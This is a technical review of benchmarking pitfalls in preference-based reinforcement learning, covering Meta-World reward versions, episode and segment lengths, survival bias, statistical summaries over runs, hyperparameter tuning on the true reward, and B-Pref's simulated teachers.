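Meta-World scores from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same method on tasks of the same name, because the benchmark's rewards changed after its release. The developers replaced many of the original V1 rewards after users reported problems with them. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the gap between its baseline scores and those in the original Meta-World paper to this change, but says that better tuning might also have raised its baselines.

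V1 takes one reward, for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall, and adapts it to other tasks by removing steps. The full sequence is to move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal and descend again. For the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward per step starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 on success, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

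McLean and colleagues measured the effect by training the same methods on both sets of rewards. The methods learn ten tasks at once from the true reward, without preferences. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three methods that differ in how they share a neural network between tasks.

| Method | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 |
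| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 |

When McLean and colleagues ran MOORE and Soft Modularization on V2 rewards, MOORE had no lead. A 2024 paper had listed success rates of 88.7 for MOORE and 71.8 for Soft Modularization, but MOORE's figure came from V2 rewards and Soft Modularization's from V1.

They think V2 helps mainly because rewards of similar size across tasks make it easier for an agent to estimate future reward. That explanation applies only partly to preference-based learning on a single task. An oracle teacher's labels don't depend on the reward's scale, and PEBBLE's reward network has a bounded output whatever the scale of the true reward. A badly scaled reward could therefore hurt the performance of only the reference agent, which trains on it directly.

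The versions also produce different labels. Suppose one segment shows the arm lifting an object high and carrying it to the goal, and another shows it moving the object straight there at table height. A V1 teacher may favour the first segment because V1's sequence includes the lift even where there is no wall. The V2 designers tried to remove such preferences, which come from the reward and are unrelated to the success condition.

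V1's reward is also difficult to learn because it depends on whether the gripper closed on the object earlier in the episode, so the same observation and action can earn different rewards at different times. A network that takes only the current state and action as input cannot represent such a function exactly. V2's designers aimed to avoid this dependence on earlier events.

The current library offers both sets of rewards, and its task names end in "v3" although no third set exists. A task's name is therefore not enough to identify its reward. McLean and colleagues want researchers to state the version they used and to run their own baselines instead of copying published numbers.

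Goal positions cause similar confusion. Meta-World's standard single-task setting fixes the starting position and the goal, so an agent can succeed by memorising a single movement. *PEBBLE* used the newer rewards and randomised both positions, which is harder and more realistic. It also matters whether the agent can see the goal. Meta-World's multi-task setting includes the goal's coordinates in the observation, while the meta-learning setting, in which agents must adapt to new tasks, replaces them with zeros. A reward network that receives those zeros cannot measure the distance to a goal that moves.

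### Which tasks still separate methods

*PEBBLE* reports results on six Meta-World tasks: drawer-close, window-open, door-open, button-press, drawer-open and sweep-into. With enough oracle labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all six tasks, and it beat the preference-based PPO baseline in every one. Drawer-open and sweep-into took far more labels, with budgets of up to 50,000 queries, compared with at most 10,000 for the other four.

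Drawer-close and window-open are the easiest of the six tasks. On these two, Lee and colleagues found little difference between choosing queries at random and choosing the ones the reward network was least sure about, while on the others choosing by uncertainty generally did better. A new method has little room to show an improvement on a task where even random queries work. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues kept only button-press and sweep-into, and PEBBLE's lead over PrefPPO was especially large on these robot-arm tasks.

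Preference-based agents can learn all six tasks. The tasks are useful for comparing methods when labels are scarce or contain errors, and sweep-into and drawer-open are the most useful because agents need more labels to learn them. Recent papers, such as *UBP2*, often test on more tasks. *SENIOR* combines six simulated manipulation tasks with four on real robots.

Success in simulation can be defined the same way when agents receive camera images instead of exact positions. The simulator can still set the success flag from the puck's coordinates. But a low score is harder to explain, because the agent may have misjudged the puck's position even if the reward network learned the right goal. Lee and colleagues left images out of *B-Pref* for this reason, since learning to interpret them is a separate problem.

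A real robot has no built-in success flag, so somebody has to watch each trial and decide whether the drawer is open, or fit sensors to detect it. Lee and colleagues mention sensors that earlier researchers installed to provide rewards: accelerometers for detecting an opened door, thermal cameras for pouring and motion capture for tracking objects. The same equipment can check a success condition. Some groups train a classifier to recognise success from examples, but an agent trained against a classifier may learn behaviour that the classifier wrongly labels as success, so a person still needs to check the final trials. Real trials are also slow, so researchers run few of them, and a result of 8 successes in 10 has a standard error of 0.13, the same as in simulation.

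## Episode length, early endings and segment length

An agent's return or success rate depends partly on how long it has to act. Preference-based experiments involve three lengths: the episode length, the length of the segment shown to the teacher, and the training length, which is the total number of steps the agent trains for.

| Tasks | Steps per episode | Steps per segment | Segment as a share of the episode |
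|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, in *B-Pref* | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Meta-World, in *B-Pref* | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Gym's Hopper and Walker2d, with human labels | up to 1,000 | 100 | at least 10% |

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tests an offline method on a public dataset of human-labelled segments, each three seconds long. The Meta-World datasets in the same experiments hold 400 episodes and 200,000 steps per task, or 500 steps per episode.

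Step counts also depend on how often the program records the simulation. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) cuts Gym's 1,000-step episodes to 500 steps by recording less often, so each step covers more simulated time.

A longer episode gives a slow start less weight. A walker that spends 100 steps getting up loses 10% of the maximum return in a 1,000-step episode, but 40% in a 250-step one.

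Training length varies much more than the other two. Metcalf and colleagues trained their walkers for 500,000 steps, while Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million. In *B-Pref*, with a budget of 2,000 queries, the walker's labels run out after about 200,000 steps. The learned reward stays fixed after that, and further training can improve the agent but can also lead it to behaviour that the reward overrates. In offline work, "training steps" usually means updates to the networks, since the agent takes no new steps in the simulator.

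Online papers count steps instead of episodes because episodes can differ in length. A million steps contain 1,000 full episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 20,000 episodes if the robot falls after 50 steps every time.

### Choosing a segment length

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second segments for their robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 25-step segments for Atari. When they shortened the robot segments to a single step, performance dropped sharply, and they would have needed many more comparisons to compensate. A longer segment was more helpful than a shorter one, but less helpful per frame.

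Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which the time people needed to compare them grew roughly in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what was going on. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those researchers had, in less than ten times as much human time.

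A simulated teacher answers instantly however long the segments are, and benchmarks count each answer as one query. Simulated tests therefore don't measure the extra time a person would need to judge longer segments. A fair comparison between two methods uses the same segment length for both.

Segment length also affects how strong a preference the reward network can predict. *B-Pref* limits the network's output to between −1 and 1. With one-step segments, the summed rewards of two segments could differ by at most 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula could not give a preference probability above 0.88. With 25-step segments, the sums can differ by up to 50, which removes this limit in practice. A steady reward difference of 0.1 per step gives a probability of 0.92 over 25 steps and 0.993 over 50.

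Where rewards are rare, short segments produce more ties, because more often neither segment contains a reward. Christiano and colleagues found many such ties in Atari, but because they compared segments instead of single states, ties never made up a large majority of the labels.

### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

A constant $c$ added to the learned reward of every step cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula when both segments have $H$ steps. With $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ for their summed rewards,

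$$(\hat R_1 + cH) - (\hat R_2 + cH) = \hat R_1 - \hat R_2$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the learned reward at each step adds $cL$ to the learned return of an episode of $L$ steps. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. If the agent's behaviour can end the episode, $L$ can differ between policies, and the constant can change which policy is best.

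Suppose a walker can either walk for a full 1,000 steps, earning 0.2 of learned reward per step, or fall at step 50, earning 0.1 per step until then. The table shows the effect of lowering the learned reward by 0.3 at every step.

| | Steps | Reward per step | Return | Reward per step, less 0.3 | Return, less 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | −0.1 | −100 |
| Falling | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.2 | −10 |

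Walking is far better under the original reward, but under the lowered reward the agent does better to fall over as soon as it can. Both rewards fit the labels equally well. Over a 50-step segment, walking earns 10 and falling earns 5 under the original reward, compared with −5 and −10 under the lowered one. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both rewards give a probability of 0.993 that the teacher prefers walking.

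Subtracting a constant of more than about 0.205 per step from the reward gives falling a higher return than walking. Discounting changes this threshold but doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.99, the lowered reward still gives falling a higher discounted return (about −7.9) than walking (about −10.0).

The labels don't determine the constant, so it depends on incidental details, such as the network's random starting weights or how its output is rescaled. Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to a mean of zero. This is harmless in fixed-length episodes, but if episodes could end early, any step with a below-average reward would have a negative value and penalize the agent for staying in the episode.

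Fixing the episode length solves the problem. Suppose the fallen walker has to lie on the ground for the remaining 950 steps, earning 0 per step under the original reward. Walking then earns 200 in total and falling earns 5. Under the lowered reward, walking earns −100 and falling earns −295, so walking is still ahead by 195.

A time limit that applies to every episode is harmless for the same reason, since no policy can make it arrive sooner. But the reinforcement learning algorithm needs to treat the limit as an interruption, not as a state in which all future reward is zero.

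### Endings that reveal the task

An early ending can also make a poor reward look good. In Gym's Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so an agent whose learned reward is positive everywhere collects more reward by staying upright, even if the reward network has learned nothing from the teacher. A constant reward of 1 per step would be enough to train the agent not to fall.

When Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from the robot tasks, they changed the true reward to include a penalty when the robot leaves the permitted range of heights or angles. The episode continues after a fall, and the agent has to learn about the penalty from the labels. Returns on these modified tasks are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the standard Gym versions.

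Atari games still restart after the player dies, but the agent receives no signal when a life or game ends, so its experience is one continuous episode. When an oracle teacher supplied the labels, Christiano and colleagues had it penalize the end of each game, except in Pong. They told human contractors to count a possible death in a clip as definitely bad, and to treat a clip that starts after a death as average play.

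*Mitigating Covariate Shift* also adds a penalty to the true reward. For the Hopper, the reward subtracts three times the squared distance between the height of the robot's centre of mass and 1.3, and it includes no survival bonus. A hopper whose centre of mass sinks to 0.3 therefore loses 3 per step. A teacher who compares segments by this reward will penalise the low posture, so the labels contain the information that an early ending would otherwise reveal.

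### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The clearest experiments on early endings come from adversarial imitation learning, which also trains an agent on a learned reward. A classifier learns to distinguish an expert's recorded steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that the classifier classifies as the expert's. If $D$ is the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert, two common choices of reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

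Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that these methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. An agent that receives only positive rewards therefore gains by prolonging the episode (survival bias), while one that receives only negative rewards gains by ending it (termination bias). Either bias can look like successful learning if the task happens to reward the same behavior.

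Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out how strong survival bias can be. Suppose a perfect classifier pays $R$ for each expert action and 0 for any other, and the expert's last action completes the task and ends the episode. An agent can copy the expert up to that last action and then alternate for ever between a wrong action and a right one. It gives up a final payment of $R$ and receives $R$ at every second step instead. With discounting, this pays whenever

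$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge 1$$

which holds for any γ above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 the left side is nearly 50, so looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

They then tested the biases on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square. In DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Episodes in these two worlds can end early only in success, while episodes in the other three can also end early in failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which it should do only after opening the red one. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

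For some agents, Jena and colleagues left the classifier untrained and fixed $D$ at 0.5, so the reward was a constant of about +0.69 or −0.69. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, negative | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
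| Learned, always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned, either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

An agent given a constant negative reward solves Empty every time, although the reward contains no information about the goal. A perfect score on that task therefore doesn't show that a method has learned anything from the expert. In GoToDoor, the agent with the constant negative reward heads for the nearest door, which should be the red one a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give 25% in their text, but their table lists 38%.

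Each figure comes from 60 episodes, 20 for each of three runs, so the difference between 93% and 97% on GoToDoor means little. The failure of the positive rewards is far too large to be chance. Episodes with those rewards always ran to the time limit, as expected if the agents had learned to put off finishing.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. They mark this state with an extra input, so that the classifier can estimate whether the expert would have ended the episode. In preference-based learning, the equivalent would be to pad a clip that ends early with copies of the end state until it reaches the full segment length. A constant added to every reward would then also apply to the end state, so it would no longer favour long or short episodes.

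Jena and colleagues object that one shared end state does not distinguish good endings from bad ones. In their tests, this remedy reached only 26% on GoToDoor. However, they tested their own on-policy version of Kostrikov and colleagues' off-policy method, so this change may explain part of the shortfall.

They prefer the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative and did best in the table. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. This weakness could be serious on a walking task, but the five grid worlds could hardly have exposed it, because in all of them the agent has to end the episode to succeed.

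### DERAIL's EarlyTerm tasks

In adversarial imitation learning, the formula for the reward often fixes its sign, so researchers can predict the bias, but a reward learned from comparisons can be positive in one run and negative in the next. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) observed the effects of this variation in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− are two tasks adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. Each has three states and a limit of 10 steps. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until it reaches the limit, or enter the third and end the episode after two steps. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue until the limit, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode early. A method that always favors longer episodes, or always favors shorter ones, will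 do well on one task and badly on the other.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, the best-known adversarial imitation method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. A published GAIL score on a task with early endings may depend on which implementation the researchers used.

They also ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method 15 times on each task, with labels based on the true reward. Its results ranged from random to expert level. All segments had the same length and every step had the same true reward, so every comparison was a tie. The labels therefore provided no signal to move the reward network away from its random starting values, and an agent succeeded only if those values happened to favour the right choice.

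An oracle teacher gives the same answers in both tasks, because all the segments within a task are equally good. But the tasks have opposite best policies, so no method that learns only from equally long segments can reliably solve both, however well it trains the reward network.

Comparing segments of different lengths would supply the missing information. Suppose the teacher compares a full 10-step episode with one that ends after two steps, and the network assigns the same reward $c$ to every step. The two sums then differ by $8c$. The teacher prefers the longer episode in EarlyTerm+ (a return of 10 versus 2), which pushes $c$ above zero, and the shorter one in EarlyTerm− (−2 versus −10), which pushes $c$ below zero. *B-Pref* excludes such comparisons, which is safe as long as all its episodes have the same length.

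### Which benchmarks still end episodes early

Control Suite episodes always run to their full length, and Meta-World episodes normally do too, even if the arm succeeds sooner. Scores on these tasks therefore have no survival or termination bias unless researchers change the settings.

Stopping Meta-World training episodes at the first success would be harmful. In sweep-into, an arm that hovers with the puck just outside the hole can collect 2,960 in reward, while one that sweeps the puck in at step 100 could earn at most 1,000 before the episode stopped. Even an agent trained on the true reward would therefore learn to hover.

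The standard versions of Gym's Hopper and Walker2d still end the episode when the robot falls, and so does MotrixLab's walker. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on tasks including Gym's double pendulum, where episodes normally end when the poles drop. HalfCheetah and Reacher have no such early endings.

Hopper and Walker2d matter most for preference-based work because D4RL provides recordings of both and researchers have collected human labels for them. The Walker2d labellers had instructions to mark a segment down if the robot was about to fall, even if it had covered more ground. Their labels can lower the reward for stumbling, but they cannot determine the additive constant in the reward, because every segment has 100 steps. An episode that ends after 50 steps is too short to contain a full segment, so unless the program extends such episodes, the labels don't cover the earliest falls.

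Gao and colleagues deal with the constant by setting every negative output of the reward network to zero on Hopper and Walker2d. They leave the reward unrestricted on their other tasks, which they say have no early endings. They report that performance on some Gym tasks collapses without an output restriction. They suspect that negative rewards lead the agent to take dangerous actions outside the recorded data, a problem specific to offline learning.

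The restriction ensures that staying upright never lowers the agent's total reward, which is part of what the agent should have learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and print earlier published scores beside their own. On one set of Hopper recordings, the standard Bradley-Terry reward scored 64.3 in their version and 11.6 in the version that Kim and colleagues published in 2023. On the matching Walker2d recordings, the scores were 69.5 and 72.1. The two versions may differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the restriction.

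Papers that use tasks with early endings could make their scores much easier to interpret by reporting the average episode length next to the return. In Walker2d, two walkers might both get a return of 1,000, one by standing still for the full 1,000 steps and the other by running at 4 metres per second and falling after 200 steps.

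## Averages over runs and the choice of settings

Two runs of the same preference-based method can produce very different agents even if only the random seed differs. The policy, the learned reward and the choice of queries all depend on one another, so small early differences can grow. If a walker happens to get onto its feet early, the teacher can compare clips of standing with clips of lying down, and the reward network soon learns that height matters. Otherwise, much of a small feedback budget may go to clips of the walker flailing on the floor.

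A single run can therefore be very hard to interpret. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used vision-language models (AI models that can interpret images) as teachers for a robot-arm soccer task. The largest model gave wrong labels 29.6% of the time, and its agent had a return of 85. A smaller model gave wrong labels 35.6% of the time, but its agent had a return of 301. They also trained agents on labels with random errors at the same two rates, and the returns were 3 and 362, respectively. In both comparisons, the agent trained with fewer wrong labels did far worse. With one run for each of the larger models, there is no way to tell whether this is a real effect or luck.

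### Mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends several ways to summarise a handful of runs, and the accompanying library, rliable, implements them. Here $x_{m,n}$ denotes the normalised score of run $n$ on task $m$, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task.

- The mean is the average of all the scores.
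- The median is the middle value of the $M$ task averages. On a single task there is only one average, so this median equals the mean.
- The interquartile mean pools the scores from all tasks, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average amount by which the scores fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n})$$

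A score above the target counts as zero shortfall, so a very high score on one task cannot make up for a low score on another.

Suppose two methods each have eight runs on one robot-arm task, scored by success rate. Method A fails completely in two runs and does very well in the other six. Method B reaches 0.8 in all eight.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 in all eight runs |
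| Mean | 0.725 | 0.8 |
| Middle value of the eight runs | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Optimality gap | 0.275 | 0.2 |

The interquartile mean of method A drops both failed runs and two of the perfect ones, leaving 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.95. A reader who sees only that average would not guess that the arm learned nothing in one run in four. This failure rate is probably the most important fact about the method for someone who plans to train a single robot with their own labels, since a failed run also wastes the labels.

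Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons to recommend the interquartile mean with large sets of video games in mind. Some Atari agents have normalised scores above 50 on a single game, which can dominate a mean over 55 games. A success rate can't exceed 1, so a good method has no extreme high scores, and trimming mainly removes its failures. Trimming can also hide successes. If six runs score 0 and two score 1, the interquartile mean is 0.

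Pooling scores across tasks can even hide a method's complete failure on one task. If a method scores 0 in all ten runs on sweep-into and 0.9 in all ten runs on each of three other tasks, the zeros make up the lowest quarter of the forty scores. The interquartile mean leaves them out and is 0.9, while the mean is 0.675. Lee and colleagues avoid this in *B-Pref* by computing the interquartile mean separately for each task. With ten runs, rliable drops two scores at each end and averages the other six, so it can still leave out two complete failures. With five runs it drops one at each end, and with three it drops none, so the interquartile mean equals the mean.

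For success rates, the optimality gap with a target of 1 is one minus the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) and *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) wrongly explain it as the number or proportion of runs below a threshold. For method A, half of the runs are below 1, but the optimality gap is 0.275.

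Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting a performance profile, which gives the share of runs above each possible score. Method A's profile starts at 75%, so the failures are obvious. With eight runs on one task, printing all eight scores is even simpler.

### Confidence intervals

A bootstrap confidence interval estimates how much a summary score might change if researchers repeated the experiment with new runs. For method A, a program draws eight scores at random from the eight runs, putting each one back before the next draw, so a run can appear several times or not at all. It computes the mean of the eight scores, repeats both steps thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. When there are several tasks, the program draws separately from each task's runs, which is called stratified sampling.

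Method A's interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.98 for the mean and from 0.25 to 1 for the interquartile mean. Both intervals contain method B's 0.8, so eight runs are too few to show which method is better. The interval is wider for the interquartile mean, although that is supposed to be the more stable summary. Its stability comes from pooling many tasks and doesn't carry over to a single task where each run either fails or succeeds.

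Method B's interval has zero width because its eight scores are identical. This is misleading, since a method that fails in a quarter of its runs still has a 10% chance of eight successes in a row. The bootstrap only resamples the observed runs, so it can't account for failures that didn't occur in them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, and that intervals from three runs are too narrow even across 26 games. The intervals in *B-Pref* come from ten runs on one task at a time, so they need some caution too.

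### How many runs researchers use

*B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, uses ten runs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), averages over three. Two papers from 2026, by Kharyal and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, use five. For each number of runs, the table gives the chance of missing a serious problem.

| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure if a quarter of all runs fail |
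|---|---|
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 6% |

More runs take more computing time, which makes them impractical for large benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games to find out how many runs are enough. Median scores needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. They also examined published comparisons on six Control Suite tasks, where the agents trained on the true reward. Most methods did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten, and the researchers concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious. Preference-based methods add randomness through the reward network and the choice of queries, so there is little reason to expect them to need fewer runs.

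The results of Shin and colleagues suggest how much three-run averages can vary. They compared five ways of choosing queries for offline learning. On one dataset, which contains expert recordings of the half-cheetah, an agent trained on a constant reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, so the way of choosing queries should hardly matter. Yet the five scores ranged from 86 to 176, where 100 is the score of the agent trained on the true reward. Much of that range is probably due to chance. Shin and colleagues also conclude that choosing queries by disagreement between reward networks beat random choice on all five of their main tasks, but in their table random choice scored higher on a traffic-merging task, by 110 to 89.

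Counting wins can make weak evidence look strong. Li and colleagues studied labelling errors that depend on the clips, such as errors on pairs that look alike. With 10% of labels wrong, they report that these errors did more harm than uniformly random ones in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their table (83%). But the eight comparisons on each task share one set of five runs with uniform errors, so if those runs were lucky, all eight kinds of error would look more harmful. On quadruped-walk, the five runs had a mean return of 575 and a standard deviation of 270, which gives a standard error of about 120. One of the eight kinds of error counts as more harmful there with a return of 568, only 7 lower.

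They also tested RIME, a method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels, against three methods that don't. RIME came first of the four in 6% of cases on cheetah-run, 37% on walker-walk and 44% on quadruped-walk. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did badly on cheetah-run but better than chance on the other two tasks.

Some significance tests treat several results from the same run as independent. On walker-walk, Kharyal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for R4's lead over QPA in final return. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The reported means and standard deviations give 0.005 only if each method contributed about 50 independent values, ten from each of its five runs. With five values per method, one per run, the same means and standard deviations give a p-value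 of about 0.43. A correct test could give a lower p-value than that, because the averages of the five runs may vary less than the 50 values.

Their tests on the area under the learning curve are consistent with five values per method. They report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three of the six tasks, but only on humanoid-stand are all four printed p-values below their threshold of 0.0125.

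### Tuning on the true reward

Every method has settings that somebody has to choose, such as the learning rate, the size of the networks, and the number of queries in each batch. There is an argument that the usual way of choosing them undermines the whole test:

1. Researchers choose a method's settings separately for each task.
2. To choose between settings, they need a score for each one.
3. In a simulated benchmark, the score at hand is the true return or the success rate.
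4. A real user has no true reward, so the published result depends on information that the user would lack.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues state that all settings were "optimized independently for each environment". PEBBLE's learning rate is 0.0005 on the walker, 0.0001 on the quadruped and 0.0003 on the robot-arm tasks, and the time between batches of queries also differs. For PrefPPO on the robot-arm tasks, they chose from four intervals between batches and five batch sizes, 20 combinations in all.

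They don't say what measure they used to choose the settings. It was probably the true return or the success rate, because these are the scores they report for everything else.

The tuning also uses labels that don't appear in the reported budget. Testing 20 combinations of settings once each, with 10,000 queries per run, would use 200,000 labels. A simulated teacher can provide these automatically, but a person answering 900 queries an hour, roughly the pace in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, would need more than 220 hours.

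Picking the best of many trial runs also inflates the score. Suppose all 20 combinations are equally good and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 20 runs will score about 0.19 above the true average. Researchers can remove this error by running the chosen settings again with new seeds, but they will still have used the true reward to choose those settings.

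The argument is weaker as an objection to comparisons between methods. If PEBBLE and PrefPPO were tuned equally thoroughly, their ranking may well be right even though both scores are higher than a user could expect. But researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. Kharyal and colleagues took some care over this. They ran the other methods with their default settings and again with R4's schedule of collecting more labels early in training, which made no difference or did harm. They then reported the stronger version, which they needed the true return to identify.

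The design of the simulated teacher can also depend on the true reward. R4's teacher sorts clips into rating classes by their true return. Early in training on walker-stand, the class boundaries are 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, close to the return of a walker that lies on the floor. On walker-walk, they start at 0 and go up in steps of 10. These boundaries separate slightly better early behavior from slightly worse, and setting them requires knowing what returns are typical early in training. A person might make similar distinctions by eye, as Kharyal and colleagues intend, but no one would give that person the right boundaries for each task.

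### Choosing settings without the true reward

The simplest remedy is to use the same settings on every task. Kharyal and colleagues mostly do this for R4, but the agent's learning rate is five times higher on walker-walk and cheetah-run than on the other tasks, and R4 collects labels 20 at a time instead of 10 on humanoid-stand. Kharyal and colleagues took the agent's settings from the earlier QPA paper, and Li and colleagues similarly took their set-up from the RIME paper. Borrowing settings leaves researchers less room to tune, but it doesn't fully answer the objection if the earlier researchers chose those settings by true return on the same tasks. A stricter test would be to tune a method on the walker and button-press, then fix the settings and report results only for the quadruped and sweep-into. A real user could also tune a method on simulated tasks with known rewards before using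 it on a new task.

A user could also set some labels aside and choose the settings whose reward network predicts them best. This works for settings of the reward network but helps little in choosing the agent's learning rate. In online learning, each setting also leads to different clips, so a fair comparison needs one common set of held-out pairs.

The third step of the argument leaves out the option of having a person watch the finished agents and pick the best. Finding the best of 20 takes only 19 comparisons if the judgments are consistent. A benchmark could have its simulated teacher make these comparisons and count them, along with the labels from the trial runs, towards the feedback budget. Offline methods would benefit because they can reuse one set of labels for every setting, while online methods need new labels for each one.

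The choice of settings matters more for some methods than for others. On Reacher, Kharyal and colleagues found that RbRL's performance depended heavily on the number of rating classes, while R4's stayed about the same. When they varied the smoothness of R4's ranking step on the double pendulum, 83% of runs within a wide range of values learned a successful policy.

Independent checks also need working code. Li and colleagues excluded TREND, another method designed to handle wrong labels, from their comparison because they had no public code for it.

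## Simulated teachers and their errors

A simulated teacher is much faster than a person and gives researchers control over the errors in the labels. If a method does badly with human labels, the cause could be slips, boredom or a different idea of what counts as good walking. With a simulated teacher, researchers can add one kind of error and leave everything else unchanged.

Early tests mostly used an oracle teacher, which makes no errors. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and built *B-Pref* around teachers with deliberate flaws.

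### B-Pref's teacher, line by line

*B-Pref* has four tasks: walker-walk and quadruped-walk from the Control Suite, and button-press and sweep-into from Meta-World. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO on them with six teachers. PEBBLE's largest budgets were 2,000 queries on the walking tasks and 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks.

All six teachers are the same program with different settings. The program adds up the true reward of each segment and then works through four steps:

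1. If both sums are below a skip threshold, it discards the query.
2. Otherwise, if the sums differ by less than an equal threshold, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise, it draws a preferred segment at random, with better segments more likely to win.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that choice.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true reward in place of the learned one and two extra settings:

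$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\big)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the better segment. The discount γ gives earlier steps in the segment less weight, and is separate from the discount used to train the agent.

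The Oracle has an infinite β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds set to zero. Each of the other teachers changes one of these settings.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always prefers the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs more often when the two sums are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one label in ten, however obvious the answer |
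| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | refuses to compare two poor segments |
| Equal | equal threshold above 0 | answers "equal" when the sums are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The main text of the paper and the code that Lee and colleagues released both use ε = 0.1 for the Mistake teacher. The value of 0 listed in an appendix is a misprint.

The Myopic teacher puts about 65% of the total weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment. Suppose one walker earns 1 per step for 40 steps, then falls and earns nothing for 10, while another earns nothing for 40 steps and then 1 per step for 10. The Oracle prefers the first walker because its total reward is 40 rather than 10, but the Myopic teacher prefers the second because its weighted total is about 6.5 rather than 3.4. If both walkers walk steadily throughout, the two teachers agree.

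### The adaptive threshold

Skip and Equal need a threshold that suits the task, because a gap of 4 between two sums may be large on one task and trivial on another. Lee and colleagues tie the threshold to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

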